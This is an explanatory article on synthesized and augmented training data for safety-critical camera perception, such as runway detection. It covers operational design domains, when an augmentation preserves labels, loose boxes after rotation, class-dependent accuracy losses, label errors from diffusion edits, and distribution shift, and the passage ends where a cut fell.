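# Synthesized training data for neural networks in safety-critical perception

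## Labels, the operating space and the kinds of synthesized data

Synthesized training data is training data that no sensor recorded in the form the neural network receives. In computer vision, it includes photographs that a program has mirrored, recoloured or recombined, and images generated entirely by a 3D renderer or a generative model. Developers use it to train perception systems, software that uses camera images to locate objects such as runways, pedestrians and railway signals. These systems need thousands of examples labelled with the correct answer, and recording them from a moving aircraft, car or train is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

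Many perception systems are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong answer can injure or kill people. A network that does well on the images its developers made may still do badly on those the camera captures in service.

Synthesized data is either augmented or fully synthetic. Augmentation makes new examples by altering recorded ones, and either keeps the correct answer or adjusts it by a rule. In a fully synthetic example, a renderer or a generative model produces the whole image.

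### How a network learns from labels

A neural network for images computes an answer from pixel values, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for these weights. In supervised learning, the usual method for perception, every training image has a label, which is the correct answer. The training program runs an image through the network, uses a cost function to measure how far the output is from the label, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this with more images, many thousands of times.

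In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Zurich company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe training as approximating a function f. This function gives the right answer f(x) for every input x, but it is too complicated for anyone to program. Training approximates it from pairs (x, f(x) + δ), where δ is a small error from measuring or labelling. The error has to be small because the network has only its labels to learn f from. If a labelling program always draws its boxes three pixels too far to the left, the network will learn to do the same. Someone also has to choose which inputs to collect. Training will run on any choice, but the approximation is likely to be good only near those inputs.

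The form of the label depends on the task. In classification, the network gives one class for the whole image, such as "runway" or "no runway". In detection, it gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. In segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road, sky or tree, to every pixel. A camera used to find the runway during a landing approach mostly needs detection. Recent runway research follows a three-stage design that originated at Daedalean. The first stage draws a box around the runway, the second finds the runway's corners inside that box, and the third uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's position from the corners. A poor box gives the later stages little usable input.

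### How the scores work

Detection scores use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a runway is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the network draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Each box covers 5,000 pixels, so together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, and the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

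Whether 0.67 counts as finding the runway depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 it does. With 0.75 it does not, and the box then counts as a false detection and the runway as missed. Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a doctoral thesis published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), derives the standard detection score from there:

- Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.
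- Accepting boxes of lower confidence can raise recall, often at the cost of precision. Plotting one against the other over all confidence levels gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the average precision (AP).
- The mean of AP over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

A common, stricter version from Microsoft's COCO image collection also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the shifted box above were the only detection of the only runway in a test set, it would pass at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and fail at the other six, for a score of 40%. COCO calls this stricter average simply "AP". Averaging over classes doesn't change the score of a detector with a single class, such as runways.

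For segmentation, the same ratio applies to pixels. The IoU of a class is the number of pixels correctly assigned to it, divided by the sum of that number, the number wrongly assigned to it and the number of its pixels that the network missed, all counted over the whole dataset. The mean over the classes, mIoU, gives a class that covers few pixels the same weight as one that fills half of every image. A network with an IoU of 0.98 on ground and 0.30 on power lines has an mIoU of 0.64, although it labels almost every pixel correctly. For a low-flying aircraft, which must not hit power lines, mIoU is more useful than the share of pixels labeled correctly.

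All these scores are averages over a test set, so they indicate performance in service only to the extent that the test set resembles what the camera will capture, in the kinds of images and their proportions.

### The operating space and the written ODD

The operating space of a perception system is the set of inputs it will receive in service, together with how often each occurs. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over images. The frequencies matter as much as the set. For example, suppose a hypothetical runway detector misses 1% of runways by day and 30% by night. For an airline that makes 5% of its approaches at night, it misses 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5% overall. For a cargo operator that makes 40% of its approaches at night, it misses 12.6%. A list of permitted conditions would not show this difference, because both operators fly by day and by night.

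Engineers describe the operating space with an operational design domain (ODD), the documented conditions under which the system should work, because nobody can write the space down in full. The concept of an ODD comes from the car industry. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses "ODD" for the learned component and "operational domain" for the larger system around it. It describes the ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution.

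For the runway camera, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, started from the geometry of a landing, using six numbers to describe the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Its nose may point up to 10 degrees left or right of the runway's direction, its wings may bank up to 10 degrees either way, and its pitch must be between 8 degrees nose-down and level.

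Researchers choose those ranges and can revise them without any change in how airliners fly. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the second version of a public runway dataset on which several of the same researchers work, sets the distance range from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, widens the descent path to between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, narrows the sideways angle to 3 degrees, and allows up to 30 degrees of bank at the far end but only 10 near the runway.

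The available tools can also shape an ODD. Cappi and colleagues first made their images with Google Earth Studio, which cannot show bad weather or a realistic night. They considered this acceptable and limited the ODD to clear daylight, a restriction that became unnecessary once they could also use Microsoft Flight Simulator. They also limited the task to approaches with a single candidate runway. Bougacha and colleagues removed the single-runway limit because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They kept the weather restriction to make their image sources easier to compare.

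ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving, calls the real conditions a system may encounter the target operational domain. Cappi and colleagues explain that no one can specify this domain fully, that designers should bring the ODD as close to it as they can, and that they must make sure the system is off outside the ODD. Meeting that last requirement depends on detecting when the aircraft has left the ODD, which fails for a class of inputs that EASA's concept paper calls "novelty". A novelty lies within every range in the ODD, but the developers would have excluded it if they had thought of one more parameter. For instance, an ODD might require daylight and no precipitation but have no parameter for glare from a low sun on a runway still wet from an earlier shower.

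Synthesized data can cover the right ranges but still have unrealistic frequencies. Bougacha and colleagues drew ten aircraft positions at random for each of three stretches of the approach to each runway, with equal probability across the whole permitted range. Real approaches cluster around a descent of roughly 3 degrees. A descent at 5.2 degrees with 30 degrees of bank is inside their ODD but very rare in practice. Uniform draws are a sensible way to reach the corners of the ODD, but they don't represent real air traffic. The generator behind the dataset also accepts bell-shaped distributions and recorded flight tracks, so developers can get realistic proportions, at least for the aircraft's position. Realistic proportions are harder to get for weather. Cappi and colleagues point out that the right distribution depends on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different climates.

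Some definitions of a representative dataset refer to the specified operating conditions, and others to the actual ones. By the definition that Cappi and colleagues adopt, a dataset is representative if it covers the ranges in the ODD and each parameter follows "the specified distribution". In EASA's concept paper, the dataset should be similar to "the actual input state space". If the specified distribution is wrong, a dataset can meet the first definition and fail the second. This matters for performance guarantees, which, according to Cima and colleagues, require that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development.

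Methods for writing an operational design domain (ODD) are still new. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, presented their method as a first rigorous characterization. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduced a tabular language for defining ODDs. Its stated reason is that EASA requires developers to define these domains but doesn't tell them how.

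### Why recorded images run short

The plainest reason to synthesize data is that real images can be dangerous to collect. Rüter worked on air-to-air refuelling, in which one aircraft takes fuel from another in close formation. Accidents during refuelling have caused severe damage and occasionally deaths, so nobody will stage a near-collision to photograph it. European rules also restrict low drone flights over towns and people, which makes it harder to collect the images a drone would need to be trained on to choose an emergency landing site.

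Real images are also expensive to collect, and they vary less than one would hope. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Airbus and researchers in Toulouse, drew on real images from an aircraft that flew landing approaches at 27 American airports. Images from the same airport showed the same runways from nearly the same points, so the researchers trained on only 1,000 of them, from 19 airports. They used a flight simulator to produce 10,000 images from 199 airports. The first *LARD* dataset (2023) took its roughly 1,800 real images from landing videos on YouTube.

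Rare conditions are covered even less well, and a network does not learn to handle them without examples. Chigot and colleagues trained a detector on only their real daytime images and tested it at eight airports it had never seen. It scored 58.6 AP by day and 15.2 AP on real night images from the same airports. At night a runway keeps its shape, outlined by lamps, but loses the texture and colours that the detector had evidently relied on.

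Someone then has to label the camera images. Rüter cites 60 to 90 minutes of manual work per image for segmentation in driving scenes. At that rate, 5,000 images take 5,000 to 7,500 hours, or roughly three to four years of one person's working time. Software that proposes outlines for a person to correct can reduce this time, and marking boxes or runway corners takes far less time than assigning a class to every pixel. Automatic labeling avoids the manual work, but even real images can then have wrong labels. The Airbus recordings were labeled automatically from the satellite-navigation positions of the aircraft and the runway, and Chigot and colleagues warn of errors where the equipment was miscalibrated or a cloud hid the runway.

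### Kinds of synthesized data

Methods for synthesizing the missing training data differ in how much of the finished image comes from sensor measurements, and the developer has to make assumptions about the rest.

| Method | What a sensor measured | Where the label comes from | What the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric and colour changes (mirroring, cropping, blurring, brightening) | The whole scene, before the change | The old label, either unchanged or moved by the same geometry | The altered image still shows what the label names |
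| Mixing of images (blending two, or putting a patch of one into another) | Each source image, but not the combination | Both old labels, usually weighted by each image's share | A blended label is a useful target for a scene that no camera could record |
| Pasting objects into photographs | The background, and the object if it came from a photograph | The place where the program put the object, plus the labels of the background | Size, lighting and position are plausible, and the network does not simply learn to spot the seams |
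| Image-to-image translation (day into night, rendered into photographic) | The layout, if the source was a photograph; nothing, if it was a rendering | The label of the source image | The translation added, moved or erased no labelled object |
| Rendering from a 3D model | Nothing in the image itself; at most some textures and terrain heights | The scene description, projected into the image | The model resembles the world in look and content, and its coordinates match what the renderer draws |
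| Reconstruction from recordings | The scene, from the viewpoints of the recording | Recorded labels or measured geometry, carried over to the new viewpoint | The reconstruction holds where no camera stood |
| Generative models | Nothing in the image itself; photographs shaped the model | The text or layout that steered the model, or labelling afterwards | The image obeys its instructions, and the model has learned the conditions in question |

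People often treat the labels of rendered images as exact by construction. The computation itself is exact. A program takes the known positions of the virtual camera and the runway's corners and converts the corners into coordinates relative to the camera, X metres to the side and Z metres ahead. The horizontal pixel position is then f · X/Z plus a constant, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For the images in *LARD 2.0*, which are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 887.

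The weak point is the runway's coordinates, which Bougacha and colleagues took from an open database of the world's runways and found to be typically a few metres off. By the formula above, a sideways error of 3 metres shifts the label by about 9.5 pixels at 280 metres. At 6,000 metres the shift is under half a pixel, but the runway has shrunk in proportion, so the error is just as large relative to the runway. Coordinates that fitted one image source often did not fit the next, because Google Earth, Bing Maps and the flight simulators each place the same runway slightly differently. To make the automatic labels good enough, the researchers calibrated every source separately. They pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway end, marked the painted threshold stripes by hand in 500 of the pictures, trained a second, small neural network to find the stripes in the others, and computed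 the true corner positions from the result.

Generative models have the opposite difficulty, because they produce images easily but not labels. Chigot and colleagues decided against them because such models need many real images to learn from and cannot produce labels automatically. The second reason is too sweeping. When a developer steers the model with a layout map, the label exists before the image, and the uncertainty is whether the model followed the map. The need for real images is harder to get around in a field that lacks photographs.

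### Where authors draw the line differently

Authors use the word "synthetic" differently. EASA's concept paper defines synthetic data as data that a simulation or algorithm generates as an alternative to real-world data. A strict reading could include a mirrored photograph, because an algorithm produces it, though hardly anyone uses the word that way. Rüter uses "synthetic" for images from a game engine and "augmentation" for changes made to them during training. The thesis tests 25 such changes, including blur, noise and colour shifts, on networks that learn from rendered images. A rendered image altered this way is both synthetic and augmented, and it remains fully synthetic under the definitions given at the start because no camera recorded any of it.

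Pasting causes similar confusion. Chigot and colleagues describe RarePlanes, a dataset for spotting aircraft from above, as 3D aircraft models inserted into real images, while Rüter lists it as a synthetic dataset alongside fully rendered ones. Both treat image-to-image translation mainly as a way to bring rendered images closer to real ones, and Chigot and colleagues classify it as domain adaptation, which covers training methods for adapting a network from one kind of image to another.

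The runway datasets fall into two rows of the table. Google Earth lays satellite photographs over a 3D model of the terrain. A sensor therefore recorded the asphalt and painted markings in a "synthetic" *LARD* image, but from a different angle than the image shows, and Bougacha and colleagues report deformed textures, as one would expect. Their flight-simulator images come from a modelled world with adjustable weather and light. The phrase "synthetic runway images" can refer to either kind, and the two differ from reality in different ways. It is safer to check what was measured and what was assumed in a dataset than to rely on its name.

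### The 2020 position of EASA and Daedalean

Aviation authorities had to address such data early. In March 2020, EASA and Daedalean published the first *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* after a ten-month joint project on neural networks aboard aircraft. EASA called it a first major step towards "learning assurance", its term for a development process that gives grounds for trusting a trained network.

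Rüter quotes two EASA statements on synthesized data. The first is that the design and testing of safety-critical models "should rely on simulated/synthesized data", because new data costs very little once the system for making it is in place. The second is that developers should never use such data "without proper analysis and mitigation of the domain biases", however realistic it looks. The two are compatible because a large, cheap supply of images can still come from the wrong distribution. Both statements were advice in a research report, so they do not establish what the rules now require of synthetic data in a safety case.

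The claim about cost has held up well. For *LARD 2.0*, generating the images took 15 to 40 hours of ordinary computing per source, and labelling a source's images took a few minutes once the calibration was done. But putting the system in place took a good deal of work, including quality control as well as calibration. Five sources at nearly 30,000 planned images each should have given almost 150,000, but about 110,000 remained after the researchers removed images with smeared markings, undulating runways or a camera inside a hillside.

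The advice to use synthesized data is bolder for testing than for design. A test set from the same renderer as the training set has the same faults, so a network that has learned those faults will pass. The analysis of biases therefore has to rely on something other than that test set, and people have been slower to follow this half of the advice. Cappi and colleagues, who set out in 2024 to build a dataset along the lines of the coming certification standards, agreed that accepting synthetic images requires a rationale and some activity to verify it, but left both to future work.

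## When an altered image keeps its correct label

Augmentation saves labelling work because each altered image reuses the label of the original recording. But an alteration can make that label wrong, and a network learns wrong labels as readily as correct ones. The program that mirrors or darkens a photograph cannot check the label, so the developer has to argue, for each kind of alteration, that the label still holds.

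### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be the true labelling function, which gives the right answer f(x) for every image x, and let t be an alteration, such as darkening by a fifth. The simplest guarantee is invariance:

f(t(x)) = f(x)

The altered image has the same correct answer as the original, so it can keep the original label. For example, a slightly darker photograph of a runway still shows a runway in the same place.

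Some alterations move things around in the image, and the label then has to move with them. The guarantee in this case is equivariance:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x))

Here t′ is the matching change to the label. For example, mirroring an image 1,024 pixels wide moves a point from horizontal position u to 1,024 − u, so a box that spans 200 to 300 moves to 724 to 824. Invariance is the special case where t′ leaves the label unchanged. An alteration that satisfies either equation is called label-preserving.

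Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, state the condition in terms of level sets. A level set is all the images that share one correct answer, and an alteration that keeps the label must never move an image out of its level set. They also prove that if some altered images leave their level set but keep the old label, a network flexible enough to fit every training label will give the wrong answer on those images. Longer training can't remove the error, because the network already fits its labels perfectly.

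Nobody can write f as a program, so each equation is a claim about the world that needs justification. Albumentations' *Choosing Augmentations for Model Generalization*, a guide to a software library for altering training images, has the heading "Every Transform Is an Invariance Claim".

Whether an altered image looks realistic does not determine whether its label is still correct. Albumentations' *What Is Image Augmentation?* gives the example of a greyscale picture of a parrot. No colour camera would record it, but it still obviously shows a parrot. Dense fog, by contrast, can look natural and hide the object that the label names.

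### How the task, the class and the strength matter

A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 10 degrees, but it becomes a 9 after a rotation of 180 degrees. The larger rotation does no harm if a detector only has to draw a box around each digit. Mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, so a program that keeps the original class will train the network to confuse the two. The program could swap the classes instead, but its developer has to anticipate the problem. Mirroring also swaps parallel runways, which pilots tell apart as left and right. A change of hue that leaves a pedestrian's label correct can turn a red railway signal yellow.

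Balestriero and Bottou's group measured how much the effect of random cropping depends on the class. They ran six trained networks on smaller and smaller crops from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaged over all classes, the label seemed to hold until the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. Some classes needed only 8%, but recognition of others began to suffer at around half. A common training recipe uses 8% as its lower limit for every class. A network's recognition of an image is only a proxy for whether the label is correct, but the six networks largely agreed on where each class began to fail.

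In object detection, cropping and rotation can also leave an object partly out of frame, so its label must be either kept or discarded. NVIDIA's data-loading library DALI has a function for rotating bounding boxes that, when the image keeps its size, discards a box if less than a set fraction of it remains in frame, by default a tenth. Most objects do not reach the corners of their boxes, so the part still in frame may contain only background, and the label then names an object with no visible pixels.

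Fog can do the same to a runway in the middle of the image. Uniform fog multiplies the difference in brightness between an object and the ground beside it by about exp(−3d/V), where d is the distance and V is the visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 2,000 metres, a runway 280 metres away keeps about 66% of its contrast, and one 6,000 metres away keeps about 0.01%. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels, so no trace of the more distant runway remains in the pixels. If the program copies the label from the clear photograph, the network can fit that label only by relying on something else, such as where runways usually appear in the picture.

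Vidimlic, Levin and colleagues (2021), in *Image Synthesisation and Data Augmentation for Safe Object Detection*, added artificial weather and lighting to images of airports. Their detector scored 50.3 AP on the basic test set and 18.1% less on an altered version. Training on altered images raised the score on the altered test by 15.6%. Because the same software altered the training and test images, the gain shows that the network learned to handle the software's artificial weather, but not whether it can handle real weather. If the fog added to a test image hides the runway completely, a label copied from the original image penalises a detector that correctly reports nothing.

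Mixing images makes the correct label even less clear. SamplePairing, a 2018 method described by Vidimlic and colleagues, averages images A and B pixel by pixel and keeps A's label. Averaging is symmetric, so the same picture can also appear with B's label. The method still reduced validation error, probably because the contradictions even out over many random pairs. MixUp, a 2017 method, blends the labels in the same proportion as the images. This removes the contradiction, but the blend can still resemble a third class. For example, some railway signals show all their colours through one lens. Averaging pure red, (255, 0, 0) in RGB values, with pure green, (0, 255, 0), gives about (128, 128, 0), a dark yellow. The blended label is then half "stop" and half "proceed", but the image most resembles "caution".

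### The box around a rotated object

Even a simple rotation can make a label inaccurate. Detection boxes have horizontal and vertical sides, so a rotated image needs new upright boxes. The program usually has to compute each one from the old box, without the object's outline, so the new box may not fit the object closely.

Suppose the object is an ellipse 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the program turns the image by 30 degrees. The usual method turns the old box as well and then encloses it in an upright one:

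- width = 100 cos 30° + 50 sin 30° ≈ 112
- height = 100 sin 30° + 50 cos 30° ≈ 93

The tight box around the turned ellipse is a good deal smaller:

- width = √(100² cos² 30° + 50² sin² 30°) ≈ 90
- height = √(100² sin² 30° + 50² cos² 30°) ≈ 66

The tight box lies inside the larger one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, about 5,960 / 10,410, or 0.57. A network that reproduced the larger box perfectly would pass at only two of the ten COCO thresholds. The IoU falls quickly as the angle grows, from 0.89 at 3 degrees to 0.72 at 10 degrees.

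The original box alone does not determine how large the new box must be after the image is rotated. A rectangle that filled the original box would need the 112-by-93 box, while the ellipse needs the 90-by-66 one. A pixel mask removes the ambiguity, because the program can rotate the mask and draw a new box around it. Runway datasets that record the four corners are just as safe, provided all the corners stay in the frame.

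In *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021) measured how much loose boxes reduce detection accuracy. They trained detectors on rotated COCO images and scored them against tight boxes computed from masks. A detector trained with enclosing boxes as labels reached 35.2 AP on upright test images and 18.5 on images turned by 30 degrees. Computing the labels as if each object were the largest ellipse that fits in its original box raised these scores to 38.2 and 30.0. Adding a modified loss function, which ignores small disagreements at angles where the labels are uncertain, raised them to 39.3 and 32.7.

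On a dataset of transparent objects in bins, training on rotated images labeled with enclosing boxes did worse than training without rotation. The score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 stayed at 79.1, while at 0.75 it fell from 54.3 to 28.5. The detector still found the objects but drew their boxes too large. Testing only at 0.5 would have missed this error, which matters if a later stage computes distance from the size of the box.

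The ellipse can cut the corners off a rectangular object, and it has not replaced the older method. Albumentations' *Rotate* still uses the largest box by default and offers the ellipse as an option. Its default range is 90 degrees in either direction. NVIDIA's function also expands the box unless the developer chooses otherwise.

### What valid augmentation does to learning

Correctly labelled mirror images improve training even though they add no new recordings. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) attributes this benefit to averaging. Its argument covers alterations that form a group, such as rotations, where combining any two gives another in the group and any one can be undone. An image's orbit is the set of versions that the group can produce from it. Under mirroring, the orbit contains the photograph and its mirror image.

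Training works with the network's average cost on a limited sample, which stands in for its average cost on all possible images. Chance in the sample makes this estimate vary. Augmentation replaces the cost of each recorded image with the average over its orbit. If L is the cost and L̄ the orbit average, then

variance of L = variance of L̄ + average variance within orbits

and augmentation removes the last term. Suppose there are only four images, all equally common. Runway A costs 0.8 and its mirror image 0.4, while runway B costs 0.3 and its mirror image 0.1. The mean is 0.4 and the variance 0.065. The two orbit averages are 0.6 and 0.2, which also have a mean of 0.4 but a variance of only 0.04. The estimate is still aimed at the right value and scatters less around it. In practice the training program picks one random version each time an image comes up, and the averaging happens over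 many repetitions.

The variance between orbits remains, because mirroring an image of an airport does not add a new airport to the data. Chen and colleagues also assume more than correct labels. They require the altered images, with their labels, to be exactly as common in reality as the originals. An upside-down runway is still a runway, but an airliner's camera will hardly ever record one. When the assumption holds only approximately, averaging still lowers the variance but adds a bias that depends on how far the altered images are from the real distribution. Augmentation can then do more harm than good even though every label is correct. The basic theory does not cover crops and fog, because they cannot be undone. A newer analysis, *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), can be extended to alterations that do not form a group.

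### Better averages and worse classes

Random cropping usually raises a network's average accuracy, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained the same ImageNet network many times while lowering the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The effect also carried over to other tasks. When they froze the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and reused it to classify species, accuracy on one species was 30% if the original training had used cropping and 70% if it had not. A developer who downloads a trained backbone may therefore inherit losses that nobody has looked for.

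Part of the apparent damage came from the test labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with corrected labels that allow several right answers per image. The number of classes that lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy under the strongest cropping fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the corrected ones, and the barn spider's loss disappeared.

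The remaining losses arise in a way that matters for safety. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but the program still labels it "car". The network then starts to classify wheels as cars, and accuracy falls on the "wheel" class, even though that class's own crops may be correctly labelled. Similarly, a crop from an image labelled "academic gown" may show only the flat cap worn with it. About a tenth of the confusions involved unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. The same problem could arise in street scenes, where a crop of a cyclist may show only the bicycle.

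This explains why an earlier remedy failed. Balestriero's group had stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy, which left the misleading car images in place. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional false answers:

| Cropping strategy | Average accuracy, all classes | Average accuracy, 50 most harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (down to 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% |
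| Mild for every class (down to 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Reduced for the 50 classes that attract false answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last strategy recovers nearly half of the difference between strong and mild cropping, at a cost of 0.1 points on average.

Balestriero's group found similar class-by-class losses from weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small and doesn't alter images, so wrong labels are not the only cause. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, concluded that the problem is general, because ordinary training maximises an average, and gains in one class can offset losses in another. After each round of training, their method gives more weight to classes with low accuracy. It also keeps every class's weight above zero, since otherwise all the weight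 goes to whichever class is currently worst and training never settles. On six datasets, the method made accuracy more even across classes, with little loss in average accuracy.

Generative models have not solved the problem. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) reports that, in a test on cat and dog breeds, images from FastGAN, an image generator designed for small datasets, cut accuracy on the rare Birman cat from 47.5% to 30.0%. Traditional augmentation widened the gap between common and rare breeds by 15.7%, while images from a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to the breeds narrowed it by 13.1%.

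### Alterations that a model has learned

Mirroring an image follows a known formula, so its effect on the label is also known. An image translator that turns day into night, or a diffusion model that repaints a scene from a text instruction, produces whatever pixels its training has made likely, so there is no rule t′ for calculating where the objects ended up.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Fidelity* that translation methods without constraints on content may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. Guiding a diffusion model with a layout or an edge map keeps the geometry closer to the original but does not guarantee a match. If the model erases a pedestrian and its bounding box remains, the detector learns to raise false alarms. Adding a pedestrian without a box is more dangerous, because training then treats that person as background and penalizes the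 detector for finding them.

Most of the available figures come from research on image editing in general and count discarded images, so they are only a rough guide to label errors in driving or flight. *VIBE* (2026) describes cleaning the training data for an image editor. Checking the edits with a language model removed about 15% of the data, and the remaining images followed their instructions well. But an edit can follow its instruction and still move something the instruction didn't mention, and diffusion editing had shifted some faces from their original positions. Standard detection methods missed the associated flaws, and a geometric check on face alignment removed about 35% of the data.

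Comparing an image before and after editing does not easily reveal meaningful changes. *DEAL-300K* (2025) reports that diffusion editors alter every pixel slightly, so subtracting one image from the other flags large areas where nothing meaningful has changed. A separate network, trained for that paper to find the real changes, classified 94.7% of pixels correctly on another dataset. Removing objects is also unreliable. *DiffSeg30k* (2025) lists incomplete removal among the failures of its automated edits, along with errors in the masks that mark the area to edit.

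### What filters achieve

Many developers copy the old labels to the altered images and rely on a filter to catch bad ones. In *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues (2025) extracted the edges from photographs of construction sites, generated new images from the edges and a text prompt, and kept the original bounding boxes. Their filter combined a statistical comparison of whole sets of images, a visual quality score, and a measure of how well an image fits a text, but none of these tests whether a worker is still inside the box.

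A more cautious approach is to relabel the edited image. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes edits that put camouflage on vehicles. A detector drew new boxes, people corrected its mistakes, and only the class came from the source image. The developers also removed images with invented vehicles, distorted outlines, unfinished areas or merged objects. The extra work gives up part of the saving that made augmentation attractive.

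In the best direct test of filtering so far, filtering the altered images lowered the detection score in 11 of 18 comparisons and raised it in 7. Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, started with 200 labelled photographs from each of six datasets. A diffusion model repainted labelled objects in place, and the program pasted each result back into its photograph with the original bounding boxes. Adding the new images improved detection on four datasets and worsened it on two, including road traffic, where the score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. The filters checked that the edit had stayed local, that its border showed no sharp break and that enough pixels had changed.

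These checks do not test whether the repainted object still fills its box or belongs to its class, so the result provides little evidence about filters that do. It does show that a plausible quality check can remove useful images. The individual comparisons are also uncertain, because each condition had three training runs and results varied widely between runs on some datasets.

A filter that uses a trained network to judge labels can also remove correctly labeled data from hard scenes, which a test set for a safety-critical system should keep. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) addresses edits that leave errors along object outlines. Its method discards poor images, then ignores pixels on which the network's error is far above or below the usual level for their class. But a large error may mean either that the label is wrong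 or that the label is right and the scene is hard.

### Justifying a transformation

For alterations that follow a formula, a developer can begin by limiting the parameters and giving a reason for each limit, so that others can examine it. For runway images, rotation might be limited to 10 degrees because of the bank angle allowed in the operational design domain (ODD). The limits should depend on the task and, where necessary, on the class. They should also cover combinations of alterations, since an image can stay readable after blurring or darkening alone but become unreadable after both.

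Developers can calculate some of the limits from physics. In the fog formula above, even the largest possible contrast, 255 brightness levels, shrinks to a single level at a distance of V · ln(255)/3, or about 1.85 times the visibility. If the visibility is 2,000 metres, that distance is 3.7 kilometres, and a program can remove the label from any runway farther away. The true limit is shorter because asphalt never contrasts that strongly with grass and every camera adds noise. To set it properly, a developer would have to measure the actual contrast and the noise.

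After training, the results for each class can show that the limit on altering images was too loose. Kirichenko's group recommends training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false negatives and false positives for each class. Better results on a class in the second network suggest that the original augmentation was too strong, although the altered images at fault may belong to a different class.

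Human checks matter most for learned alterations, which have few parameters that can be meaningfully bounded. The checker should label the altered image without seeing the old label, because people tend to find what they have been told is there. If a random sample of n images contains no wrong labels, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no errors supports a rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Each class that matters needs its own sample. If pedestrians appear in 1% of the images, a random 300 will contain about three images with pedestrians, which is too few to estimate how often the model erases a pedestrian.

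## Why correct labels do not make training data representative

A training set can have a correct label on every image and still prepare a network poorly for service. Representativeness depends on which images the set contains and in what proportions, so it cannot be established by checking each image against its own label.

Let P be the distribution of images the camera will capture in service (the operating space), and let Q be the distribution from which the synthesized training set is drawn. The problem comes from differences between P and Q.

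### What the usual guarantees assume

A test score is useful because it estimates the error rate on untested images. Suppose a developer draws n test images at random from some distribution and keeps them out of training. With 95% confidence, the network's true error rate on that distribution is at most the measured rate plus √(ln 20 / (2n)). With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

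This holds for any network and any distribution, but the prediction only covers the distribution that supplied the test images. If they came from Q, another 90,000 would narrow the margin around the error rate on Q to 0.4 points but reveal nothing more about the error rate on P. Guarantees based on the training error likewise apply only to the distribution that supplied the training images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009) that most machine learning research assumes a single fixed distribution, and they work out what one can still prove without that assumption.

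Correct labels help in one respect. If the same image would get the same label in both distributions, P and Q differ only in their inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. This is better than having labels that disagree, but it guarantees little.

### Wrong frequencies, missing inputs and impossible inputs

The mildest fault is that the training set contains every kind of image that occurs in service, but in the wrong proportions. A more serious fault is that some kinds are missing from the set. The set can also contain impossible images, which never occur in service, such as one of a runway that undulates because the terrain model underneath it is wrong.

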